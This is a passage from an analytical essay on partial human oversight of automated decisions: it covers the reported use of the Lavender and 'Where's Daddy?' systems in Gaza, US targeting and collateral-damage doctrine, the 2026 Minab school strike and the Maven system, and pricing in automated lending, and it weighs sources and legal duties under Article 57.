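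People chose the rating at which someone became a target. B., a senior officer, told Abraham that on days without enough high-rated people, they attacked at a lower threshold because they were under constant pressure to find more targets. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. B. said it also marked police officers and civil defence workers at times when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly.

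About two weeks into the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. This is a reasonable way to measure an error rate, since with 300 cases the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. But as Abraham describes it, staff checked only affiliation, not whether a person still had the phone on file, whether software could tell when he was home, or how well it counted the people living with him.

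The 90% figure also applies only to the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. Suppose that threshold marked 20,000 people, 18,000 of them correctly, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 more, half of them militants. Only about 72% of the longer list would be correct. The definition of affiliation matters too. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the people checking the sample used the term just as loosely, the 90% figure overstates the share of fighters.

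According to the officers, a person then had to confirm only that a suspected junior militant was male. The army believed the armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice meant the machine had probably made a mistake. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. After he approved a target, permission to bomb was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage". He felt that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

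The check took little effort and caught one kind of error, a woman marked as a target. If ten in every hundred marked people were wrong and three of those ten were women, a check that caught all three would raise the share of correct targets from 90% to 93%, but the seven men would still get through. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, which a check for a male voice can't detect.

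B. nevertheless defended the system. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another source thought that junior militants weren't worth an intelligence officer's time. Wolf's (2025) legal study, *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, uses the reports on Lavender as an illustration without assuming they are true. Wolf also sees no inherent reason for such software to wrongly mark more civilians than human analysts would. However, the sample measured only Lavender's errors, so it can't show whether Lavender or the analysts did better.

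The IDF describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence. It says Lavender is not a list of militants eligible for attack, and that analysts may not rely solely on a person's inclusion in it. Human Rights Watch gives a reason to doubt that Lavender is only a database. In February 2023, Unit 8200's head of AI presented a tool that uses machine learning to rate people and find "new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool based on the same technology.

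Later reporting supports parts of both accounts. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Sixteen people described databases, including Lavender, that listed suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. At least eight officers said the amount of verification varied by unit. Some officers would confirm that a man was a militant only if they overheard him talking about his involvement in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, being listed in Lavender was enough. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. The IDF may have had the rule it describes while some units ignored it. It is still unknown how many did so, or for how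 long.

### Where, when and with which weapon

The officers told Abraham that the army preferred to bomb suspected militants at home because it was easier to find them there. Its surveillance systems could link everyone in Gaza to a house. People chose the policy of bombing homes, and software supplied each address. "Where's Daddy?" and similar programs supplied the time by tracking thousands of people at once and alerting an officer when one seemed to have come home. The officer then marked the house for bombing.

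People chose to attack targets in their homes because targets were easier to find there. Targets tend to be at home when their families are too, so homes were close to the worst place to attack for bystanders. Russell warned that an optimiser will often push unconstrained variables to extreme values, and in this case people did something similar without an optimiser.

Fairly junior officers could decide whom to track. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system in one day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. He told Abraham that the decision seemed serious in retrospect.

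A standing rule reportedly determined the weapon. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants marked by Lavender, to save more expensive ones. One of them said this spared some junior militants in high-rise buildings, because killing one person there would have taken an expensive bomb that destroys a single floor. The rule also affected which neighbours were killed, since the army could destroy a building of only a few floors with everyone inside.

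Kingsley reports another reason for using unguided bombs. Two officers said that by November 2023 the air force was running low on the kits that turn them into guided ones. The military says that the rules of war always governed its choice of munitions.

### Permitted and expected civilian deaths

Permission to bomb still depended on a collateral check. According to the officers, in this check the army compared the number of civilian deaths its rules allowed with a *collateral damage estimate*, a forecast of the civilian deaths and damage the attack would cause.

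One of Abraham's sources put the limit at 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and another put it at 15. B. said that the limit fluctuated and at one point fell to five, which made attacks difficult when a whole family was home. The army authorised more than 100 civilian deaths on several occasions when the target was a senior commander. The sources said that officers applied the limit for junior militants without weighing the military value of each one against the expected harm.

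The evidence for the limit itself is strong. The New York Times reviewed military records and checked the orders with officers who knew their content. According to Kingsley, an order issued at 1 pm on 7 October 2023 authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. In earlier conflicts, many strikes had gone ahead only after officers concluded that they would hurt no civilians, and the limit had rarely reached 10 or more. From 5 November, officers needed special approval for a strike on a low-ranking militant that would endanger more than 10 civilians, unless he was an immediate danger to Israeli troops. The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but said it had consistently followed the law.

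The dispute is about how officers used the number. If 20 deaths was the most a mid-ranking officer could approve without asking a superior, the officer still had to judge whether a particular target justified 5 or 15. The IDF says its procedures require individual assessments and forbid striking whole categories of target without them, which fits this reading. Abraham's sources say officers treated any number below the limit as acceptable, which could have happened under the same written order.

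For comparison, a US general who served in the campaign against Islamic State told a defence magazine in 2021 that he had needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. Low-level commanders typically had a limit of zero expected civilian deaths.

A limit protects people only if the estimate is roughly right. Seventeen soldiers and officials told the Times that intelligence officers routinely used a simple statistical model. The military had divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most a few city blocks in size. It compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each sector with pre-war levels to estimate how many residents remained, and officers typically assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. If half of a sector's residents had left, a house that once had ten was counted as having five. Abraham's sources say that, to save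 time, the army did not watch the houses to see how many people were inside.

Statistics can estimate totals better than conventional intelligence, but an officer deciding on a strike needs to know about a single house. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* (Just Security), Alon Sapir recalls that Allied mathematicians in the Second World War used serial numbers to estimate German production of Panzer tanks at 246 a month. Spies had reported 1,400, and German records later showed 245.

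Suppose ten houses had ten residents each before the war, and half of the neighbourhood has since left. The remaining 50 people have gathered in two of the houses, 25 in each. The model estimates five people per house, which is the correct average but wrong for every house. Under a limit of 20, an officer could therefore approve a strike on either occupied house. The tracking software would flag only those two houses, because no one comes home to the other eight. Waiting for a person to come home therefore selects the houses where the estimate is too low.

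Something like this seems to have happened in a strike that Kingsley describes, which hit a three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City on 16 November 2023. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel. Sixteen members of one family had lived in the house before the war, but two surviving brothers said 52 people were inside when it was hit and at least 42 of them died. The surrounding area was largely empty. If 80% of its residents had left, the model would have estimated that about three people were in the house (16 × 0.2 = 3.2), which is within even a limit of five.

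The model also depended on people being able to charge their phones and get a signal, which they often could not do during the war. From November 2023, US special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model's estimates were catastrophically imprecise, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance. The military did not address questions about the model in its statement to the Times.

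Human Rights Watch found what may be some of the underlying data in the source code of the Israeli military's public evacuation website. The data included population figures for each of the 620 blocks, consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used these data for.

### Whether the target was still there

An alert that someone has come home soon goes out of date. One of Abraham's sources described a target who was home at 8 pm. When the air force bombed the house at 3 am, he had already moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a family's home where the target turned out to be absent. One source said officers sometimes checked the location again, but at other times it was enough that the man had been in the house within the last few hours.

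Eight officers told the New York Times that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike. Kingsley reports that one strike in November 2023 targeted a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad, whom intelligence officers had last checked on seven hours earlier. He survived because he had left, but the strike killed two women.

The army had little chance of learning from such errors. In earlier wars, it had checked after each assassination whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him. Abraham's sources say that it dropped this step for junior militants marked by AI, to save time. Kingsley reports that even when the military reviewed its strikes, it rarely tried to count the civilian dead. The army had measured how accurately Lavender identified militants, but it had almost no way to measure how often the target was home or the estimate of civilian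 casualties was right.

### What Article 57 requires

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, covers several of these variables. Under Article 57(2)(a), people who plan or decide on an attack have three duties:

- **Verification.** They must "do everything feasible to verify" that the people or objects they will attack are not civilian and are lawful military objectives.
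- **Precautions.** They must take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, so as to avoid or minimise harm to civilians.
- **Proportionality.** They must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the direct military advantage they anticipate.

Israel is not a party to the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross and others regard these duties as customary law that binds Israel. Israel accepts a somewhat narrower version of the duty to take precautions.

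Checking that a target is male helps meet only the duty of verification. Even a perfect check that someone is a Hamas fighter would do nothing to meet the other two duties, precautions and proportionality. Wolf places the choice to attack him at home mainly under precautions, and says it would appear to maximise collateral damage rather than reduce it. A fixed limit on civilian deaths can't establish proportionality by itself, because proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage and the limit doesn't change with the target's military value.

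"Feasible" is open to interpretation. Wolf reads it as allowing an army to weigh the civilian lives a precaution would save against its military disadvantages, such as slower operations. Suppose a precaution halves the number of civilians that software wrongly marks. If two in ten marked people are civilians, the precaution saves one in ten from wrongful attack. If only one in a hundred is a civilian, it saves one in two hundred. The precaution might be compulsory for the first system but not for the second, so an army has to measure a system's error rate before it can know what the law requires.

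Sapir applies this duty to the estimates of how many people were in a building. He expects the IDF to argue that better intelligence was often unobtainable early in the war, that an estimate was better than nothing, and that Hamas's use of human shields made precautions harder. He concedes that these arguments may hold for many strikes, but says they can't justify a general practice of not looking, because drones covered all of Gaza around the clock and the IDF could observe any building within minutes. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their analysis of Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) conclude that the system violates humanitarian law. The IDF maintains that its practice is lawful, and the legality of any particular strike depends on details that it has mostly not released.

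### A member of the group and the man in the house

Wolf divides verification into stages, and argues that the duty to do everything feasible applies to each of them:

1. *Legal qualification*: people decide which classes of person they may lawfully attack, such as members of Hamas's military wing.
2. *Choice of method*: they decide how to sort individuals into targets and non-targets, for example by soldiers' observation or with software.
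3. *Choice of features*: they decide which characteristics count as evidence. A uniform is strong evidence that someone is a soldier, whereas frequent changes of phone are weak evidence and have to be combined with other signs.
4. *Classification*: software or a person applies those features to an individual, and a human operator may then confirm or reject the result.
5. *Identification and location*: someone or something finds that individual, which again involves choosing a method, choosing features and applying them.

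He presents this as a framework for analysis, not a description of how any army works. The separation of the last two stages is the framework's most useful part for understanding partial approval.

Classifying a man means deciding whether he belongs to a group, while identifying him means deciding whether the person at a given place is that man. On a traditional battlefield, a soldier who sees someone in an enemy uniform usually only needs to classify that person, because the location is obvious and the name doesn't matter. But when software classifies a man from his data and no one knows where he is, the army also has to identify him.

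Suppose an analyst spends a week on one man and correctly concludes that he is a Hamas fighter. The next day the fighter gives his phone to his brother, who takes it home. The tracking software shows the fighter arriving there. An officer listens in, hears a man's voice and approves the strike. The bomb kills the brother and his family, even though the analyst was right about the fighter and the officer was right that the voice was male. To save them, someone would have had to compare the voice with a recording of the fighter or look at who was in the house, since more work on the fighter's file would not have helped.

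Wolf points to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war. The attackers mistook the embassy for another building; they did not misjudge its legal status. He argues that if the law required care only in deciding who or what may be attacked, an attacker could undo that care by carelessly misidentifying the target, without breaking the law.

It is not publicly known whether "Where's Daddy?" identified people in any way or only located their phones. According to Human Rights Watch, phone location isn't accurate enough to establish where a particular person is at a particular time. The position may be too rough, and people in a war often change phones or numbers. Israeli officers had better methods. Kingsley reports that they sometimes hacked a target's phone to listen to nearby conversations, and could in some cases tell how many floors he had climbed. But they often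 lacked the time to do this for low-ranking militants.

These probabilities multiply, as they did with supplier payments. Suppose Lavender is right about a man's affiliation in 90% of cases, he still has the phone on file in 90%, and he is still in the house when the bomb falls in 80%. If the errors are independent, 65% of strikes find the right man at home (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.65). Perfect knowledge of affiliation would raise this only to 72%. Only the first percentage comes from a reported measurement. The other two are invented, and the army would have had to check its strikes afterward to measure the real figures.

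### One strike at a time

Approving a strike also doesn't determine how many other strikes there will be. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that when an army can produce targets by the thousand and approve them in seconds, a human signature on each reveals very little about who is dying or on what scale. This is an opinion piece by a severe critic of the war, but his point about scale does not depend on Lavender making mistakes. Even if the software marked only real militants, enormous numbers of civilians could still die if the army allowed each strike to kill up to 20 of them.

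The Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don’t* (2026) explains that humanitarian law assesses proportionality for each attack, based on the information reasonably available at the time, and not from the totals of a whole war. This protects commanders from blame for what they could not have known, but it leaves limits on total civilian harm to policy.

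Kingsley reports that an Israeli military order of 8 October 2023 permitted strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials called the order a precaution to cap the number of strikes, while a scholar at West Point warned that officers might treat the limit as a quota. The military removed the limit two days later, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they believed were legal.

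## Military targeting as a process: whether other people review the remaining choices

One officer described spending 20 seconds confirming that a target in Gaza was male. Such a narrow approval may be a sensible division of labour, even though it sounds careless, if someone else checks the building, another person chooses the weapon and another estimates how many civilians will die. The IDF defends its procedures in roughly this way when it points to the separate roles of the analyst, the intelligence officer and the commander in a strike.

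Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studies military technology, developed the general argument in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She argues that armed forces distribute control across a long targeting process, in which many people make decisions before anyone fires. Debates about human control of weapons tend to focus on the person who fires. For example, a pilot might drop a GPS-guided bomb through cloud onto coordinates that someone else supplied. The pilot can't see the target and didn't choose it, but that doesn't mean the strike lacked human control.

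This is a strong objection to judging oversight by a single approval. In the supplier payment example, a clerk's check of the account counted even if the manager never saw the number. But an organisation chart shows only who is supposed to review each variable. An assessment of oversight also has to establish, for each strike, whether those people did the review and what information they had.

### Who settles what in a US strike

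The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) explains how US forces should choose and attack targets. The military has since revised this manual, so some details may have changed. The 2018 edition divides the work into six phases, which can overlap:

1. *Objectives.* The commander of the operation sets priorities and the criteria for identifying targets.
2. *Target development.* Analysts collect what they know about a possible target in an electronic folder. A validation board or similar body checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement.
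3. *Capabilities analysis.* Specialists work out which weapons would have the desired effect, and trained analysts estimate the harm to civilians.
4. *Decision.* Planners assign forces, weapons and times. The commander, or someone the commander has delegated, approves, rejects or changes a ranked list of targets.
5. *Execution.* Units plan the mission in detail, and staff confirm that each target is still worth attacking and accurately located.
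6. *Assessment.* Staff work out what the attack did, including any damage to civilians.

Military lawyers advise the commander and staff on targets. As the process is written, then, someone reviews nearly every variable that reportedly went unchecked in Gaza, and no one person has to review them all.

The process is weaker where it depends on someone having doubts. In a step called vetting, intelligence agencies check what a target is and flag concerns about attacking it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made vetting optional and meant it for targets that a commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation, because vetting every target would strain the agencies. This is a reasonable way to ration experts, but it won't help with a building that everyone has confidently misidentified. The agencies' answers also don't restrict the commander's authority to attack.

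The last check before an attack can also be light. For targets planned in advance, the steps during execution "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", although they can lead to changes or a cancellation. The commander normally hears a summary of the plan. A coordinating board reviews all of the next day's targeting, but the manual warns it against getting too involved in tactical decisions. The commander and the board may therefore have the least detail about any one building, even though they see the most of the plan.

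### How analysts estimate civilian harm

The 2015 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, which the military had replaced by July 2024, sets out a five-level procedure. An analyst first looks up the radius of a weapon's dangerous effects in a table and uses it to draw a hazard area. If the area contains no civilian buildings or other objects of concern, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can stop. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, which takes more account of the weapon, the surroundings and ways to reduce the harm. For example, a delayed fuse can make a bomb explode underground, which contains most of its fragments.

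To estimate casualties at the fifth level, the analyst needs a figure for how many people are likely to be in each affected building, which depends on the building's use and whether it is day or night. Suppose a table assumes 20 people per 1,000 square feet in a school by day and none at night. The estimate for a 10,000-square-foot school would then be 200 people by day. The analyst would also apply a factor for the share of them that the weapon is likely to hurt. If the records wrongly describe the school as a naval building, the analyst has no reason to count any schoolchildren.

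In the 2015 edition, a target was "sensitive" and went to a higher authority if its casualty estimate exceeded the operation's cut-off. The US military removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski, a former adviser to the Joint Chiefs quoted in Defense Daily, thinks that without such a number nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Under the 2018 manual, some strikes still go to the defense secretary or the president. The manual also rules out deciding a strike from casualty numbers alone, which is stricter than how Abraham's sources described officers using the limit in Gaza.

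Analysts learn the method in a five-day course of about 40 hours, according to a syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026). The method assumes that weapons work as designed, and it leaves out passers-by whose presence nobody can predict and secondary explosions from fuel or ammunition. The 2015 instruction calls the estimates "perishable", so an estimate may be wrong within days.

Under the instruction, the analyst who estimates the harm is also not primarily responsible for identifying the target. This division of work is natural, but it means a careful estimate can rest on someone else's mistake about what the target is.

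A separate safeguard is the *no-strike list* of places protected by international law or the rules of engagement. Civilian schools are one of its core categories, and staff have to check each target against the latest list before an attack. The 2015 instruction required commands to keep the list in a national intelligence database, but a school would appear there only after someone had noticed and entered it.

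### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during morning lessons and killed mostly children. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike (Orenstein, 2026), puts the dead at 165 or more, and Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gives at least 175.

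The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and its building had once been part of that base. According to Orenstein, satellite images show that someone fenced the building off between 2013 and 2016, opened public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to US commands, still labelled it as part of the base.

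A preliminary US inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible. In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released the Pentagon's findings.

Bloomberg described the unreleased Pentagon review in September 2026. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the administration, summarises Bloomberg's report and lists four contributing causes: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), from a Ukrainian news site, also mentions outdated data and names the AI system as Maven. Both report that at least 123 children were killed. The staff cuts are consistent with Just Security's *Civilian Protection in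 the Age of Military AI* (2026), which reports that the Pentagon's resources for preventing and responding to civilian harm have shrunk drastically since early 2025.

### Which check failed

According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, early findings indicate that the attackers aimed precision weapons at the school itself, and didn't hit it by accident while aiming at the base. The planners seem to have been wrong about the building's current use, so a more accurate weapon would not have saved anyone.

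The New York Times (2026) reports that intelligence officers are expected to update and verify old Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data with images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Orenstein writes that officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, reportedly created the coordinates from the old DIA data without doing so.

Bloomberg mentioned outdated images, so someone may instead have checked the record against an old photograph. Making the check compulsory, or allowing more time for it, would help if an officer had skipped it, but would not reveal the error if the photograph was also out of date.

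The correct information was available. The school had a website, and commercial satellite images showed the site's conversion into a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school. Just Security cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. If those reports are true, at least part of the process worked, because commanders had been warned when they went ahead.

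Orenstein places the failure in the second phase, target development, and notes that a legal review based on the same DIA label would not have revealed it. Most later checks would miss it too. A weapons specialist who believes that a building is military will choose a weapon suited to a military building. A harm analyst will look for civilians around the target, not in it. Staff who consult the no-strike list will find nothing if the school is missing from it. Similarly, Voss (2025) writes in *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* that, in humanitarian law, intelligence analysis underlies the judgement that a target is military, the assessment of proportionality and the choice of precautions.

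The argument from distributed control is seriously weakened when reviewers share the same evidence. Suppose four reviewers each catch 90% of wrong targets, and each independently examines fresh evidence. Only one wrong target in 10,000 would get past all four. But if all four rely on the same outdated record, and nothing else in the file contradicts it, they may catch none of its errors. A fifth reviewer reading that record would not help, but one person with a recent photograph might catch the mistake.

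The time of the attack also affected how many people died. The missiles struck when between 170 and 264 pupils were present. At night, the same mistake would have destroyed an empty school. A planner who thought the building belonged to a naval base had no reason to consider school hours, so the wrong label also made the choice of time more dangerous.

It's also unclear whether anyone reassessed the attack once it had begun. Orenstein describes three missiles, while Airwars says there were at least two. Orenstein says the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents after the first missile hit. The second, Orenstein says, hit that room. Investigators still have to establish whether anyone knew the result of the first impact before launching another missile.

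### What part AI played

The evidence so far suggests that people made the decision to strike. Officers reportedly created the coordinates, and under US doctrine, a commander approves the target list. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed people for the error. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* describes an internal US report that also blamed human error.

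But AI can still contribute to a decision that a human makes, because targeting systems shape how people process intelligence, as Völkerrechtsblog points out. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and supports decisions about targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used Maven in this campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

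It isn't publicly known exactly what Maven did with the school. Orenstein suggests that if Maven or a similar tool took in old DIA labels without verifying them, it would not have created the error but may have made it look more trustworthy. Maven's speed may also have contributed. Just Security reports that US forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven.

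The need for speed is a weak excuse for this particular mistake, though. If rechecking one building takes half an hour, rechecking 1,000 takes 500 hours, which 42 analysts could cover in one 12-hour shift. Buildings don't move, so the analysts could do most of this work in the weeks before a planned campaign. Checking the movements of 1,000 people would be much harder.

Software like Maven could help or hurt review by several people. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in a video quoted by ABC 17 News that staff had previously done targeting work in eight or nine systems. Using one system makes it easier for a reviewer to see the target, weapon and time together. But if every reviewer gets their information from that system, one wrong label can mislead them all.

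### Central Command's changes and the proposals in Congress

*U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that Central Command tightened its targeting procedures after the strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The Yeshiva World is a minor news site, and this section has no other source for these changes. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have proposed something similar, in which software could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

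Using more AI could be a good idea even after an accident that investigators partly blame on overreliance on AI. Suppose 5 targets in 1,000 are actually civilian buildings, and a program flags 90% of those but also 5% of the correct targets. Analysts would then have about 54 flagged targets to examine closely, including four or five of the five mistakes.

For this to work, the program would need data that didn't come from the record it was checking, and analysts would need to keep up some scrutiny of the 946 targets without a flag. The program would also need to read images well. In early tests described by Just Security, Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Current systems are probably much better, but Central Command would need to measure how often they miss a school.

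Congress has meanwhile considered extending rules on autonomous weapons to software that helps people choose targets. Just Security describes the main proposals, which are in the House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill:

- Section 1647 of the Senate bill covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. Commanders and operators would have to keep "ultimate human responsibility", which includes being able to supervise, intervene in or stop the use of force, and understanding the operational context.
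- Section 1653 of the Senate bill would require a clear and accountable human chain of command for any use of force.
- Section 1524 of the House bill would make the Pentagon update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, to include AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. The update would have to cover testing, training, human intervention and the ability to trace decisions.

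In July 2026, both chambers were about to vote on their versions of the bill. Negotiators would then have to agree on a single version, which Congress usually passes in December or January. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that President Trump separately ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September.

Of the three sections, the House provision is the most relevant to the problem at Minab, because it would apply to software that influences a decision without making it. The Senate's definition of responsibility emphasises powers that the commanders at Minab presumably already had, such as the power to stop a strike. But a commander who believes the target is a naval building has no reason to use that power. The Senate bill also requires training operators to question AI outputs, which might help more.

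Just Security criticises the proposals for neglecting the risks that AI can introduce during target development, before the decision to attack. None of the separate Senate bills that preceded the defence bill systematically requires an assessment of the harm an AI system could cause to civilians. Even a law that covered every use of AI in targeting could miss an error like the one at Minab, because the label had probably been wrong for at least ten years and may have gone out of date without any involvement of AI. A rule against attacking any building without a recent check of its use would apply whether the target came from Maven or from paper records.

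### When other reviewers are enough

Ekelhof's argument holds when each variable that could make a strike unlawful or disastrous has a reviewer with current information about it. The officer who approves the target doesn't need to know the bomb's blast radius if a competent analyst has worked it out. But at Minab, many people may have handled the target without any of them reviewing the building's current use, at least with information recent enough to be useful, which would leave that variable unreviewed.

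The date of the evidence matters as much as the reviewer's name. Most commanders would ask for another photograph if they knew that "analyst confirmed military use" was based on one from 2012. If each entry in a target folder showed the date and source of its evidence, a commander could also see when several approvals depended on one old record.

A reviewer also needs some power over whether the strike goes ahead. The commander could be required to answer a reviewer's warning in writing before the strike, but still be free to overrule it, since there may be good reasons to do so. If the reports of bypassed warnings at Minab are right, requiring a written answer might have saved the school even with the outdated label still in the database.

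Even when every variable has a good reviewer, someone has to check how the variables combine. Suppose one analyst correctly finds that a workshop beside a school is a lawful target, and another correctly estimates that a strike at midnight would hurt no children. A planner then moves the strike to ten in the morning because that is when an aircraft is free. All three did their jobs properly, but the estimate no longer applies to the planned strike. Someone has to notice this and have the estimate redone before the aircraft takes off.

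## Credit: reviewing the yes or no while models set price, limit and timing

In lending too, a sound decision about one variable can become unsound when another changes. A loan that someone can afford at one interest rate may ruin them at a higher one. Borrowers are also affected by the credit limit, the length of the loan, the fees, and when the lender makes an offer or cuts a limit, but public arguments about automated lending mostly concern whom lenders accept or refuse.

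A *credit score* is a number that estimates how likely someone is to repay. One score can feed all of these variables:

| Variable | How a score can set it |
|---|---|
| Grant or refuse | The lender approves everyone above a cut-off |
| Interest rate | A table or formula gives lower scores a higher rate |
| Credit limit | Software starts from a maximum and reduces it as the score falls |
| Length | Lower scores get a different choice of terms |
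| Fees | The lender charges weaker scores more to set up the loan |
| Timing | The lender sends an offer when a score rises, or cuts a limit when it falls |

A model calculates the score, but people generally set the cut-off and the rate table once for everyone, as standing rules. Some lenders have a person decide on approval. Others have no one review anything. In *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, Coots, Nyarko and colleagues (2025) studied a large US online platform where software approved and priced every loan.

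The variables also affect one another over time. Someone who owes €400 on a credit card is using 80% of a €500 limit but only 4% of a €10,000 limit. Lenders often treat heavy use as a sign of risk, so a low limit can reduce a person's next score, which then seems to justify the low limit.

### The same loan at two prices

Ana and Ben each ask for €10,000, which they will repay in equal monthly instalments over three years. A loan officer reads both files and approves both loans. Software then works out each rate by adding four figures:

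| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's cost of borrowing | 3% | 3% |
| Running costs | 2% | 2% |
| Expected losses | 1% | 6% |
| Target profit | 2% | 3% |
| **Interest rate** | **8%** | **14%** |
| Monthly payment | €313.36 | €341.78 |
| Total interest | €1,281 | €2,304 |

(For a loan *P* at a monthly rate *r* over *n* months, the monthly payment is *Pr* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*).)

Ben pays €1,023 more than Ana for the same loan. This is reasonable if borrowers like him cost the lender that much more in defaults. But if the software misread his salary and he is as safe as Ana, he overpays by €1,023 even though the officer was right to approve him. He will probably never find out, whereas an applicant whom the lender wrongly turns down at least knows about the refusal and has a reason to complain.

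One percentage point of Ben's rate is extra profit that the lender wants for making a riskier loan, rather than cover for losses. It costs Ben €174. The platform that Coots and colleagues studied also set a higher target return on loans where it expected to lose a larger share. A rule adds this part of the price, so a more accurate score would not remove it.

A longer term can make an expensive loan look affordable. If Ben can pay at most €250 a month, the software can extend his loan to five years, which reduces the payment to €232.68 but raises the total interest to €3,961. An officer who checks only whether Ben can afford the monthly payment will reject the three-year loan and approve the five-year one, which costs Ben €1,657 more.

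Ben's rate is unreviewed even though he sees it before he signs and can compare it with other offers, which is a real check. He is like Romer and Rosenthal's voters, who could only accept a budget or reject it. If another lender has offered him 10%, he will refuse 14%. If his only alternative is a payday loan at 40%, he may accept 14% or even 20%. He also can't see the 6% for expected losses, so he can't tell whether the lender has assessed his risk correctly.

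### What approved borrowers pay

When one group of borrowers pays more than another, lenders can usually say that the first group is riskier. In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by studying US mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored enterprises (GSEs) that bear the risk of default in exchange for a fee. The GSEs set the fee using a grid of credit scores and loan sizes relative to the value of the home. They charge the lender the same fee for two borrowers in the same cell, so a difference in those borrowers' rates can't be compensation for a difference in default risk.

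Bartlett and colleagues found that Latinx and Black borrowers paid significantly higher rates than other borrowers of equivalent risk, both on GSE loans and on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). The gaps cost Latinx and Black borrowers over $450 million a year and were largest in neighbourhoods with a high share of minority residents. *Fintech* lenders, which take applications online and assess them with software, had similar gaps to other lenders on GSE loans and smaller gaps on some FHA loans.

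In the study's 2019 working paper, the gaps were 7.9 basis points for loans to buy a home and 3.6 for refinancing. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 7.9 basis points on a $300,000 mortgage come to about $237 in the first year. These gaps may be somewhat too large, because the working paper's estimate of the total cost, $765 million a year, was higher than the published study's.

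In a separate analysis of rejections, the working paper found that traditional lenders turned down Latinx and Black applicants more often than comparable white applicants, but fintech lenders did not. A regulator who checked only the fintech lenders' approvals would therefore have found nothing wrong, even though they charged minority borrowers more. The evidence on rejections is weaker than the evidence on prices, because the data may omit a lender's legitimate reason for refusing an applicant.

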